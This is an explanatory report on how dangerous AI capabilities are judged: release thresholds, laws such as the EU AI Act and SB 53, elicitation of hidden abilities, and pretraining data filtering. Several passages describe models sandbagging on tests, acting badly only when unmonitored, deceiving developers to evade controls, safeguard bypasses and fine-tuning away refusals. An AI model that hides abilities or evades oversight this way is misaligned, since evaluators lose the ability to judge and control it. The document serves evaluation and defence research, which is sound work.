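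The threshold approach fits the models' hacking abilities less well. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public because hackers might use it to break into computer networks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic releases ‘safe’ version of its Mythos AI technology* (2026). Yet Anthropic's policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, so the company based one of its most cautious release decisions on its general judgement rather than on a level set in advance.

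The US government also acted without waiting for harm. In June 2026, it imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after researchers at Amazon found a way to bypass some of Fable's safeguards, and Anthropic suspended both models. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that the government lifted the controls 19 days later. By then, Anthropic had built a classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming. According to Anthropic, the technique exposed no hacking ability unique to Mythos-class models. If so, the controls prevented little additional risk, although they led to a stronger safeguard.

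Anthropic has two biological thresholds, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for replacing the specialists needed to develop new ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 places the model above CB-1 and below CB-2, "with some uncertainty". Anthropic reached the same conclusion about CB-2 for version 5.2. In one exercise for that version, expert teams used Mythos to produce research plans. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the work without it, compared with 8.4 days for work with Opus 5.5. But no plan scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

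The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision on CB-2, but not with how the company made it. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Anthropic never specified what higher result would have crossed the threshold, and calls its marginal assessments "a function of vibes". He also disputes its decision that the model had not reached the threshold for automated AI research, citing METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times. Faster research does not necessarily mean equally fast progress in capabilities, so the estimate does not settle whether the model reached that threshold. His complaint about CB-2 is stronger, because Anthropic could have stated in advance which feasibility score would change its mind, even if it treated that score as a reason to investigate further and not as proof.

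### What triggers a legal duty

Laws on advanced AI use a model's scale to decide which developers have duties, because regulators can measure scale more easily than capabilities. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks and secure the weights before anyone has been harmed. The European Commission can also designate a smaller model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities. Under the Commission's voluntary code, developers define levels of risk in terms of capabilities, including at least one level that the model has not reached.

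California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its most extensive requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework explaining how they set and apply capability thresholds. New York's RAISE Act will also require large developers to publish safety frameworks from 1 January 2027. Computing power and revenue are only rough guides to danger, since a small company with a more efficient training method could produce a very capable model while staying below both limits.

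Duties based on scale apply whether or not anything has gone wrong, but other duties begin with an incident. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days in California and will have to do so within 72 hours in New York, where fines for a first violation can reach $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The EU also requires reports of serious incidents. An incident can occur without observed harm. In California, for example, a model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts if the deception materially increases the risk of a catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. These reports would provide some of the evidence that Narayanan and Kapoor want.

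In California and New York, developers still choose the level of ability at which they will add safeguards. The law requires them to publish this threshold, so outsiders can criticise it if it is vague and notice if it changes, but developers usually judge for themselves whether a model has reached it. Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a risk report only in limited cases, such as when the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The policy also provides for an outside check about once a year, but only on whether the company followed its procedures.

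Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, goes further by requiring independent audits of large frontier developers every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that it is the first state law to do so. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised and added the safeguards the results required, but judging whether a model "significantly" helps a novice is much harder if the company has never defined the word.

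## Whether testing can show what a model could do

Auditors checking whether a model has crossed a threshold have to rely on test scores, as do developers deciding whether to release it. Those scores depend partly on how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's best performance. Testers who see the model do something dangerous know that it can, but if they don't see it, the model may lack the ability or they may have used the wrong prompt, tools or training.

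### Why a low score is weak evidence

Let E be the set of all the ways someone could get a model to attempt a task, including every prompt, tool and kind of further training. Let s(e) be the score that method e produces. The model's true capability, C, is the best score that any method in E would produce. Testers try only a smaller set of methods, T, so

max over T of s(e) ≤ max over E of s(e) = C

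A model can do at least as well as the best score testers get from it, and possibly better. Suppose a model would be dangerous if it could score 50% on a task, and it scores 12% when testers simply ask it to do the task, 31% when they add a search engine and 58% after fine-tuning. Testers who stopped at the search engine would report 31% and might wrongly call the model safe. Once someone has obtained 58%, lower scores from other methods don't show that the model lacks the ability.

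Even a high score proves only that the model can do the task in the test. The model may have seen the answers during training, or the task may be a poor proxy for the dangerous one.

C also depends on what E includes. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, count a model as possessing a capability if some "reasonable" prompt brings it out. A reasonable prompt can ask the model to translate French as a professional would, but it can't include a French-English dictionary, because the dictionary would supply the ability. Enough further training can also supply a new ability, so a tester who allowed unlimited training would have to call almost every large model dangerous. A useful claim that a model lacks an ability therefore has to specify how much effort the claim covers.

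Models may underperform when they recognise a test, which can widen the gap between T and E. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues that a model can behave exactly like one that lacks an ability, so behavioural tests cannot establish an upper limit on a model's capability unless the model cooperates.

People can also infer too much from this argument. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that gaps in testing create uncertainty but "do not prove that a dangerous hidden capability exists". The inequality holds for every model, even very weak ones, so anyone who wants to restrict a particular model needs another reason to suspect it, such as the performance of a similar model or a score just below the threshold.

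### What would make a low score convincing

A low score is more convincing if the testers tried at least as hard as any likely attacker would. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* compares the labour and skill of the two groups, and gives the example of a developer that employs 100 full-time contractors to try to misuse a model. The contractors probably outnumber lone terrorists, and are probably more skilled individually. If they can't get dangerous help from the model, a lone terrorist probably can't either.

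The same 100 people could not stand in for everyone who works on open models, because that community will keep inventing better methods. Developers can repeat their tests as methods improve. If the results get worse, a developer can restrict a closed model but can do little about one whose weights it has published.

Testers should therefore report the tools, computing power and expertise they used, and the number of attempts they made, along with the score. *Frontier Lag* (2026) says that a capability claim without this information is "really just a claim about a testing configuration". *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) recommends that developers explicitly publish their results as lower bounds, and that they do their elicitation before release if they will have no control afterwards.

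But even a team with a large budget could use a technique that misses an ability the model has. One way to check a technique is to try it on a model in which someone has deliberately hidden an ability.

Suppose a model is dangerous if its true score on some test is 70% or higher, and testers' methods always get within 15 points of the true score on models in which researchers have hidden abilities. If a new model scores 50%, its true score is probably no more than 65%, which leaves the developer a small safety margin. If it scores 60%, the developer cannot rule out a true score of 75%. This calculation assumes that any ability in the new model is about as hard to find as the hidden ones, which nobody can verify in advance.

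### Hiding an ability on purpose

Greenblatt and colleagues created such models in 2024. They trained language models to answer well if the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model if it did not. In the coding experiments, a model with 7 billion parameters imitated the poor answers of one with 1 billion. The researchers could measure the hidden ability by supplying the password, and then see how much of it they could recover without the password.

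On tasks that required a long answer, such as writing code, fine-tuning on a single correct example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains much less information. Examples from one subject usually unlocked other subjects too, even when the researchers had locked each subject with a different password.

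The method was less reliable when the examples were poor. If a weaker model had written them, the locked model improved but often stayed well below its true ability, however many examples it saw. Greenblatt and colleagues note that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude model, which makes Claude 3's low scores less reassuring.

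The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, which can be used when nobody can write a good example but somebody can recognise a good answer. It recovered most of the hidden coding ability. It did much worse in mathematics, because the model was imitating a model so weak that it produced hardly any correct solutions to reward. Qu's digit-string experiments had the same problem. A tester who relied on reinforcement learning alone could mistake this failure for a lack of ability.

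A password is also a very simple way to hide an ability. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained small models with the lock from the start, instead of adding it by fine-tuning, they needed two to four times as many examples to unlock them. An ability hidden for some other reason might depend on the context in a more complicated way.

### Methods that look inside the model

*The Elicitation Game* (2025) tested more ways of recovering hidden abilities. It found that fine-tuning worked but activation steering did not, according to Le, Tan and Williams-King's *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026). Activation steering adds a fixed set of numbers to a model's activations while it runs, to try to change its behaviour.

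Le and colleagues got a version of steering to work by setting one component of the activations to a chosen value instead of adding to it. In one model, this component was about −28 when the ability was locked and +68 when it was unlocked. As they raised it from the locked value, accuracy barely changed until roughly +30, about 60% of the way to the unlocked value, and then jumped. Setting the component to zero therefore recovered only 26% of the hidden performance, while setting it to the unlocked value recovered nearly all of it. A tester who had tried only zero might have concluded that the model had little hidden ability.

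Across eleven password-locked models, the method recovered 94% to 101% of the gap between locked and unlocked performance. On the models released with *The Elicitation Game*, it recovered 99% and 94% for two versions of Mistral but only 44% for Gemma-2-9B.

This method failed on models that had also undergone circuit-breaking, a kind of training that diverts the activations every time the model runs. Changing a few values could not restore coherent answers, because later parts of the network disrupted them again. Someone who used only this method would have badly underestimated what those models could do.

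The method also depends on having recordings of the model's internal activity while it is unlocked. Le and colleagues needed only two to five pairs of recordings, but for the password-locked models they used the password to get the unlocked half of each pair. A real tester would need another way to make the model answer honestly at least a few times. The recordings do not have to concern the dangerous subject, since a setting derived from school science questions also unlocked answers to a test of hazardous knowledge. But settings that unlocked abilities hidden by a prompt did not unlock abilities hidden by fine-tuning.

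*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) found that the success of some attacks on a model's weights or activations correlates with the success of new attacks that use only prompts. Altering a model can therefore help a developer estimate the risk from users without access to the weights. If testers can elicit more capability by altering a model than anyone could with prompts, their score is an upper bound on what prompts can do. The score is still only a lower bound on what someone with the weights could do.

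In November 2026, fine-tuning on correct examples was still the most widely used way to recover hidden abilities, according to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026).

### When testers don't know which model is hiding something

Greenblatt and colleagues knew which models they had locked. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) withheld that information from the testers. Sandbagging means concealing an ability during a test. One team of three or four people prepared five models, two with hidden abilities and three without. The three without could have distracting habits, such as using too many double negatives. A second team had to identify the models with hidden abilities.

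The second team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two that were hiding something and wrongly flagging the other three. The probes gave useful evidence about one model, but the distracting habits also triggered them. The team then had a further 80 person-hours in which it could train the models. It found the model it had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly.

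Training worked much better for recovering hidden abilities than for identifying which models had them. Training on one correct example of the task restored the full performance of both locked models. But it sometimes also improved models that were not deliberately underperforming, so an improvement did not prove deliberate underperformance.

This distinction may not matter much when deciding whether to release a model. The developer needs to know what the model can do at its best, whether or not the model was concealing anything, so it can train every model on correct examples before testing it. Taylor and colleagues recommend this as a short-term solution, but caution that a password lock may be easier to undo than sandbagging that arises in other ways, and that ten models and one team of testers are too few to estimate error rates.

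The developer also needs examples of the right task. When the team trained the models on tasks where the models were not underperforming, the hidden abilities did not appear. A correct example may not exist for a task that no human expert can do. Even where people can do the task, their method may not suit a model. Redwood Research mentions a test of AI research skills in which AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the humans. Training those agents to work like people might have made them worse.

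### Using the amount of training as evidence

A model that becomes good at a task after very little training probably had most of the ability already. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that adjusting 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Adjusting thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. Changing 100 of a modern language model's billions of parameters seems unlikely to add a complex new skill. *Bits That Count* similarly finds that a few bits of information, sometimes from a single example, can unlock much of a model's best performance when it already has the ability.

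This partly addresses the problem of telling whether fine-tuning has revealed an ability or created one. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, November 2026) applied the same idea to hidden tendencies. The researchers trained five small models to behave badly only when the system prompt implied that nobody was reviewing the answers. One, for example, stopped warning users about obvious dangers. Each had a control that always behaved well. The researchers tried ten kinds of attack through prompts and prefilled answers, and none distinguished the five models from their controls.

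They then fine-tuned each pair on 450 examples of the bad behaviour, but let only a small random share of the trainable parameters change. To compare results, they divided the score after this limited training by the score after unrestricted training:

R = score with a share p of the parameters ÷ score with all of them

A model that already has the tendency should reach a high R with a small p. When 5% of the parameters could change, all five models showed their hidden behaviour more strongly than their controls did. When too few parameters could change, nothing happened, and when too many could, the controls learned the behaviour as well.

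The method also worked on a model that nobody had tampered with. An earlier search had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B falsely claim to have run code, but none that made it lash out or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the parameters, R was 0.64 for the false claims about code and zero for the other two behaviours.

Kane and colleagues studied things a model could do but rarely did, so their results concern propensity, not capability. They did not measure how often the method misses a hidden behaviour or finds one that isn't there. The method also requires an auditor to supply examples of the behaviour. It might help auditors decide which models to examine more closely, but a low R is not yet good evidence that a model is safe.

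### OpenAI's search for the worst case

Testers of an open-weight model have to consider what people could do with an altered version. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) found that developers of open models typically tested only the version they planned to release, with its refusals intact. To estimate the difference this makes, the paper multiplied a model's accuracy on a harmless proxy test by the share of dangerous requests it would answer. A model that gets 70% of the proxy questions right but answers only 5% of dangerous requests would score 3.5%. If someone removed its refusals and it then answered 90% of such requests, its score would rise to 63%, although it would know no more than before.

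In tests of two families of open models, from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, the gap widened with model size. That makes sense, since a model that contains more knowledge can provide more information when it stops refusing. The score is only a rough guide to danger, because choosing the right answer from a list is easier than helping someone through a long project.

OpenAI went further before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) assumes an attacker with technical expertise, good reinforcement learning tools, the ability to collect specialised data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker could retrain gpt-oss extensively but could not build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI's researchers then played the attacker themselves, using the company's own training methods.

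The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without reducing its other abilities. They then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology, where it could search the web, and in cybersecurity, where it practised on 264 competition problems. They compared the results with those of three open models from other companies and OpenAI's closed model o3, using a version of o3 without refusals for the biology tests.

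In biology, the fine-tuned model did better than o3 on one of OpenAI's four tests and worse on three:

| What the test measured | Compared with o3 | Compared with other open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that people rarely write down | One point higher | Similar to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Lower | Slightly higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Lower | No clear difference |
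| Solving problems with unpublished protocols | Lower | Clearly higher |

On four further tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, the model performed about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with web search. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in protocols, even though Wallace and colleagues had created training data specifically for that skill.

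Cybersecurity training made little difference to gpt-oss. The model improved slightly on professional-level problems, but within the margin of error, and it scored below o3 on every test. In simulated networks, where a model had to carry out a long sequence of steps, all the models scored zero unless they received hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level problem to solve 75% of them. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of a program, but would risk discovery on a live system.

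OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed this work and concluded that the fine-tuned model had not reached the High threshold in either field. OpenAI also judged that publishing the weights was unlikely to significantly advance the biological abilities of open models. It published them for these two reasons.

### How much the gpt-oss result proves

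The study has two of the qualities that make a low score convincing. The researchers tried hard to get the model's best performance, and they described the attacker they had in mind. Their biology training raised scores on many tests, partly by stopping refusals and partly by improving the model's skills. The cybersecurity result is harder to interpret. Wallace and colleagues think the model failed mainly because it managed its time badly, misused tools and gave up too early. Better software around the model might have fixed some of that. They acknowledge that they used fairly simple tools and that their training data included no previously unknown flaws in real software.

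OpenAI did not fine-tune the rival open models, so it probably underestimated what those models could do at worst. This makes the extra risk from gpt-oss look larger than it was, so it does not undermine OpenAI's conclusion that the release added little risk. But the tests don't show whether an attacker could have pushed one of the rivals past the threshold.

Being slightly weaker than o3 leaves only a small safety margin, if any. METR (2025), which reviewed the study's methods, describes o3 as close to the High threshold because it had beaten the expert standard on three of OpenAI's four biology tests. Less than three weeks before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI had classified ChatGPT Agent as High, although its scores were similar to o3's.

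METR's review was itself limited. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 working days, and METR did not assess whether the company should publish the weights. OpenAI reported adopting nine of METR's 17 recommendations. METR was satisfied with the response to five of the six it considered most urgent. The exception was a request for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not tell METR what they were. METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the review before publication. OpenAI required one deletion, which METR says did not change its conclusions.

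An outsider can therefore see how OpenAI tried to find the model's limits, but not what result would have stopped the release. The conclusion also covers only the kind of attacker OpenAI defined for the study. METR notes that this definition excluded better-funded groups, such as a biology company that might retrain the model extensively and publish the new version.

The study also compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model with similar general abilities. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets to about half their usual size when it trained gpt-oss, but not when it trained o4-mini, so Wallace and colleagues expected o4-mini to do better in biology. After training both models to stop refusing, they found that the two performed about equally well.

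Halving the data had not noticeably changed the scores. But the two models were separate products, and some other difference between them could have hidden a small effect. A model may also learn a subject well from half of a very large collection, so we can infer little from the result about what would happen if a developer removed nearly all of it. Wallace and colleagues suggest that the result might be mildly reassuring, since an attacker may gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology.

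### An ability that an outsider found

OpenAI looked for abilities it already considered dangerous. Testers can also miss an ability because nobody thought to ask about it. In November 2026, Tu reported in *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale* that recent Claude models can predict parts of proteins that scientists have hardly studied.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which scientists write as a string of letters. Tu gave each model the beginning of a protein and asked it to continue. Models can recite famous proteins because their sequences appear in many papers, so Tu chose 668 proteins from 167 families whose function nobody knows. No family had more than three papers about it. Tu cut each protein at five points, asked for the ten amino acids after each cut, and scored the first of the ten.

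Tu then repeated the test with the letters of each protein shuffled. A model that used only how common each amino acid is would do equally well on both versions, so the difference between the scores measures how much the model uses their order. Claude Fable 5.2 was right 54% of the time on real proteins and 9% on shuffled ones, a difference of about 45 percentage points. The difference was 27 points for Claude Opus 5.5 and 9 for the older Opus 4.7, but only 1 for Opus 4.6. None of the 14 models from other developers reached 3 points. Fable 5.2 also beat ProGen3-3B, the best of the specialised open protein models in the comparison, which scored 32.5.

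Tu concludes that Anthropic trained its recent models on large numbers of protein sequences. The Claude models did better on larger protein families, as expected if they had learned from the sequences themselves. They also succeeded on 56 proteins that first became public in August 2026, after their training data ended, so memorization alone cannot explain their success. This is strong evidence that the models learned general patterns in proteins, but it cannot establish whether Anthropic added the sequences deliberately or they were included with other scientific data.

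Predicting an amino acid is harmless, and Tu did not show that the models can design a dangerous protein. But the finding gives biosecurity testers a reason to look for related abilities that a test of written knowledge would miss. It may also help explain why Mythos 5 did so well at predicting the effects of genetic changes on a virus's shell.

The low scores of the other models are less informative, because they are also lower bounds on what those models can do. Tu used the lowest reasoning setting, and a different prompt or a little fine-tuning might have produced better answers. Tu also had some models continue the raw text of a protein file, as they would have in pretraining, and they still scored close to zero, which reduces this doubt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 97% of the requests in one version of the test, so Tu left those results out.

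Outsiders can run a test like this only because the task is harmless. A developer's filters might block questions that test for a harmful ability, and the law can forbid testing whether a model can produce sexual images of children.

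## Whether removing training data removes the ability

Since tests can miss an ability that a model already has, a developer may prefer to keep the model from learning it. Refusal training happens after the model has learned the ability, but filtering the pretraining data should leave less of it for anyone to uncover. Whether filtering works matters especially for open-weight models, whose developers have few other safeguards. *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify publishing a model's weights.

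### How a developer filters training data

A pretraining collection can contain hundreds of millions of documents, too many for people to read, so O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built an automatic filter with two stages in *Deep Ignorance*. For the first stage, they had a language model pick out key terms from 24,453 documents related to biological threats. Software then searched the whole training collection for those terms, which took very little computation. More than 91% of documents contained fewer than two of the terms and stayed in without going through the second stage.

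The same keyword can appear in both hazardous and harmless documents. "Pathogen", for example, might appear in a paper on making a virus more infectious or in a hospital's advice on washing hands. In the second stage, a classifier therefore estimates how likely each flagged document is to contain hazardous material. The developer chooses a threshold and removes every document that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more hazardous documents but also removes more harmless ones. O'Brien and colleagues trained their classifier on about 198,000 labelled examples, and running it took less than 1% of the computing they used to train a model.

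The developer then trains a model from scratch on whatever is left. Developers cannot easily apply the filter to a finished model, because the weights do not record separately what came from each document. Researchers have developed methods to make a finished model "unlearn" a subject, but O'Brien and colleagues say that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, can consistently undo existing methods. In each step, the model processes a batch of examples and its weights are adjusted once.

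### Three measurements

To find out what filtering does, researchers need two models that differ only in their training data. OpenAI compared gpt-oss, which was trained on less biology data, with o4-mini, but these were separate products that also differed in other ways. With a matched pair, researchers can measure how much of the targeted ability filtering removed, how much the model's other abilities declined, and how much work it would take to restore the missing ability.

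The loss of the targeted ability is clearest as a share of what the model would otherwise have known:

loss = (score without filtering − score with filtering) ÷ (score without filtering − score from guessing)

Suppose an unfiltered model gets 50% on a test with four choices per question, and a filtered one gets 30%. Guessing would get 25%, so the unfiltered model beats guessing by 25 points and the filtered one by 5, a loss of 80%. A loss of 100% would mean the filtered model did no better than guessing.

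Researchers can calculate the loss elsewhere the same way, using tests of harmless subjects, and would like it to be zero. But the result depends on where they decide the dangerous subject ends. If they count all of virology as dangerous, a model that can no longer help a vaccine researcher will appear to have lost nothing elsewhere.

The cost of recovery is the least someone with the weights would have to spend to make the filtered model as good as the unfiltered one. It matters little for a closed-weight model, because the developer decides who can fine-tune it and on what. It may matter more than the other two measurements for an open-weight model, because anyone can try to restore the ability.

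### A filter that withstood tampering

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on the full collection and the others on filtered versions. The stricter of two filters deleted every document that the keywords had flagged, without using the classifier. It removed 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a final phase that included more specialised material. The milder filter used the classifier only in the final phase, where it removed 5%.

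The researchers measured the loss of the targeted ability with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. Someone who always picks the longest answer gets 46% without knowing any biology, so the researchers discarded the questions that three other models could answer from the choices alone, which left 868. They also made a harder version with 1,076 questions, in which the model never saw the choices side by side.

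The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version. They did worse than the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice version, but not as badly as models that had undergone circuit-breaking, which diverts their activations. Filtering had no apparent effect on tests of common sense, reading, 53 general subjects, or school and college biology. The researchers left virology and medical genomics out of these tests because both overlap heavily with WMDP-Bio. Filtering may therefore have made the model less useful to virologists without these tests detecting it.

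The most striking result was how well the filtered models resisted tampering. The researchers fine-tuned them on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the subject removed from their training data. The filtered models resisted this through 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as the other safeguards in the study lasted. The researchers also fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles, as a company might when adapting a model to its own documents. Circuit-breaking quickly stopped working, even though the articles had nothing to do with biological threats, while the filtered models knew no more about the subject than before.

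This is what one would expect if filtering prevents a model from acquiring knowledge and other safeguards only hide it. Jain and colleagues found that small models relearned a suppressed storytelling habit faster than a control model could learn it for the first time. A filtered model is more like the control, because it has to learn the subject from scratch.

O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether the filtered models could use the missing information when it was given to them. They had another AI model write 1,000 questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. They lacked the facts but could still understand and use a scientific text, and any chatbot with a search engine can find such texts itself.

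The researchers point out that if a model can find the information by searching, the user probably could too, so the model may add little. This argument is good when the answer is in a single abstract, but weaker when the user would struggle to understand the paper or would have to combine results from dozens of papers, because a model that can still read and reason might then be a real help.

Adding circuit-breaking to a filtered model made it much worse at using the abstracts, but no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information. The researchers also added documents containing false information about biological threats to the final phase of training, hoping to make the models even harder to tamper with. This worked no better than filtering alone, and fine-tuning on such documents often raised the models' scores. O'Brien and colleagues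 suspect that the documents' biological vocabulary made the models better at guessing.

All these tests measure knowledge, and answering exam questions correctly is only a small part of carrying out a biological attack. But the study used properly matched models, and it gives good evidence that filtering training data can remove a body of specialised knowledge from a model of this size.

### Anthropic's experiment

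Anthropic published a similar experiment in August 2025, the same month as *Deep Ignorance*. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tried to remove harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data. They compared six ways of classifying documents, then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered examples and the other on an equal number of unfiltered examples.

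The most accurate classifier was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large language model working from written instructions, but running it on the whole collection would have cost too much. A much smaller, fine-tuned model was almost as accurate. In a combined filter, the small model flagged documents and the large one checked them. A model trained on the resulting data scored slightly higher on the test of harmful knowledge than one trained on unfiltered data, even though combining the two classifiers should have produced the better filter.

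Chen and colleagues think this may have happened because they measured the classifiers' accuracy on documents written by AI, which differ from the documents in a real training collection. To judge a filter, a developer therefore has to train a model on the filtered data and see what the model has learned, as well as measure how well the filter sorts test documents.

The small classifier worked better alone. It reduced the model's score on the test of harmful knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would get 25%, so the loss was

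(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 ÷ 8.7 ≈ 33%

The researchers found no significant drop in general knowledge, natural science, mathematics, writing or computer code at the threshold they chose. The results for mathematics were noisy, and some other thresholds reduced the score.

Anthropic's filtering removed a third of the harmful knowledge, a much weaker result than the fall to chance in *Deep Ignorance*. One possible reason is that Anthropic's classifier looked for specifically harmful content, while the stricter filter in *Deep Ignorance* deleted everything that contained enough keywords. The comparison is rough, because the two teams used different models and Anthropic covered more subjects. Anthropic's unfiltered model also scored less than nine points above guessing, so it had little knowledge to remove, and the 2.9-point drop may be a poor guide to how filtering would affect a model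 that knows far more.

Chen and colleagues left to future research how much effort it would take to recover the removed knowledge. Their experiment therefore supports filtering as a way to reduce the knowledge in a closed model, but it is not evidence that filtering would protect an open one.

### Whether larger models fill the gap

The existing studies have found that filtering training data becomes more effective as models grow, although a more capable model might be expected to work out what its developer had removed. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, using models of the GPT-2 type with up to 1.8 billion parameters. Their larger models lost more of their performance on the filtered subject, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein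 Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026). Another team found the same trend in language models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

Maiwald and colleagues then looked for the trend in protein models, whose developers already rely on filtering. Members of Bloomfield's team had improved Evo 2's predictions by fine-tuning it on virus data that its makers had left out. But no unfiltered version of Evo 2 exists, so nobody knows how much ability the filter removed or how much of it the fine-tuning restored.

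Maiwald and colleagues trained their own versions of ESM-2, a family of protein models that learn by filling in hidden amino acids. They used five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, and several data filters. The broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives from other organisms, while the narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans. Each filtered model had an unfiltered counterpart of the same size for comparison.

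Filtering made the models worse at filling in viral proteins and had almost no effect on other proteins. The difference grew with each increase in model size. In a second test, the models predicted how mutations would affect a protein. The score measured how closely their rankings matched laboratory measurements, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning none. Between the smallest and largest models, the score for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with a filter that removed all viral proteins. For other proteins, it rose by 0.23 with or without the filter.

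So the larger filtered models did not catch up by generalising from other organisms. A large model loses more because it would have learned more from the missing data. Similarly, when the researchers removed only some families of viruses from the training data of models with 650 million parameters, the models got worse mainly at those families. These results partly support Bloomfield and colleagues' proposal to restrict sensitive virus data, which depends on models needing closely related data to acquire an ability. The models here mostly did need such data, but further training on data that the filter had allowed restored some of their lost skill at predicting mutations.

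The loss also varied widely between viruses. In the largest model, most of it came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. The unfiltered models performed best on these, so there was more ability to lose. The influenza family showed almost no loss on the mutation test. A developer who reported only the average could give a misleading impression of how much the filter protected against a particular virus.

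These results come from one kind of protein model, and the researchers trained each version only once. They also trained the models for less time than ESM-2's developers did. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models was still widening when training stopped, so full training would probably have made the filter look more effective.

### What it costs to restore the ability

Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins they had removed. This restored almost all of the lost performance at every model size. The table shows how much computing each filtered model needed to match its unfiltered counterpart at filling in viral proteins. An exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. The paper gives a price only for the largest model, and the other prices use the same rate.

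| Size of model | Computing needed | Approximate price |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million parameters | 0.29–0.44 exaFLOPs | $1–1.50 |
| 650 million parameters | 4.1–4.6 exaFLOPs | $14–15 |
| 3 billion parameters | 14–24 exaFLOPs | $47–79 |

The restored models became slightly worse at other proteins, but they lost far less than they regained. Someone could therefore spend less than $80 to reverse a safeguard that had required the developer to train the model from scratch.

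At first sight this conflicts with *Deep Ignorance*, where a filter held up through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning. But a step can be large or small. Each step in the protein study covered eight times as many tokens as a step in *Deep Ignorance*. The total amount of computing is a better basis for comparison. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each parameter and each token, so 10,000 steps in *Deep Ignorance* took roughly

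6 × 6.9 billion × 305 million ≈ 13 exaFLOPs

That is about the same as the lowest estimated cost for the largest protein model. Maiwald and colleagues make a similar calculation from the computer chips' running time and estimate that one such attack costs about $50.

The filter in *Deep Ignorance* can therefore withstand more than thirty times as many steps as many other safeguards and still be cheap to attack. If 10,000 steps cost $50, then the 300 or so steps it takes to defeat those other safeguards cost about $1.50.

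The two papers disagree about whether $50 of computing is enough to restore the lost ability fully. Maiwald and colleagues treat the 10,000 training steps it pays for as enough, but O'Brien and colleagues report that their models had not fully regained the ability by then. On the latter account, full recovery would cost more than $50, though even ten times as much training would cost only about $500 in computing.

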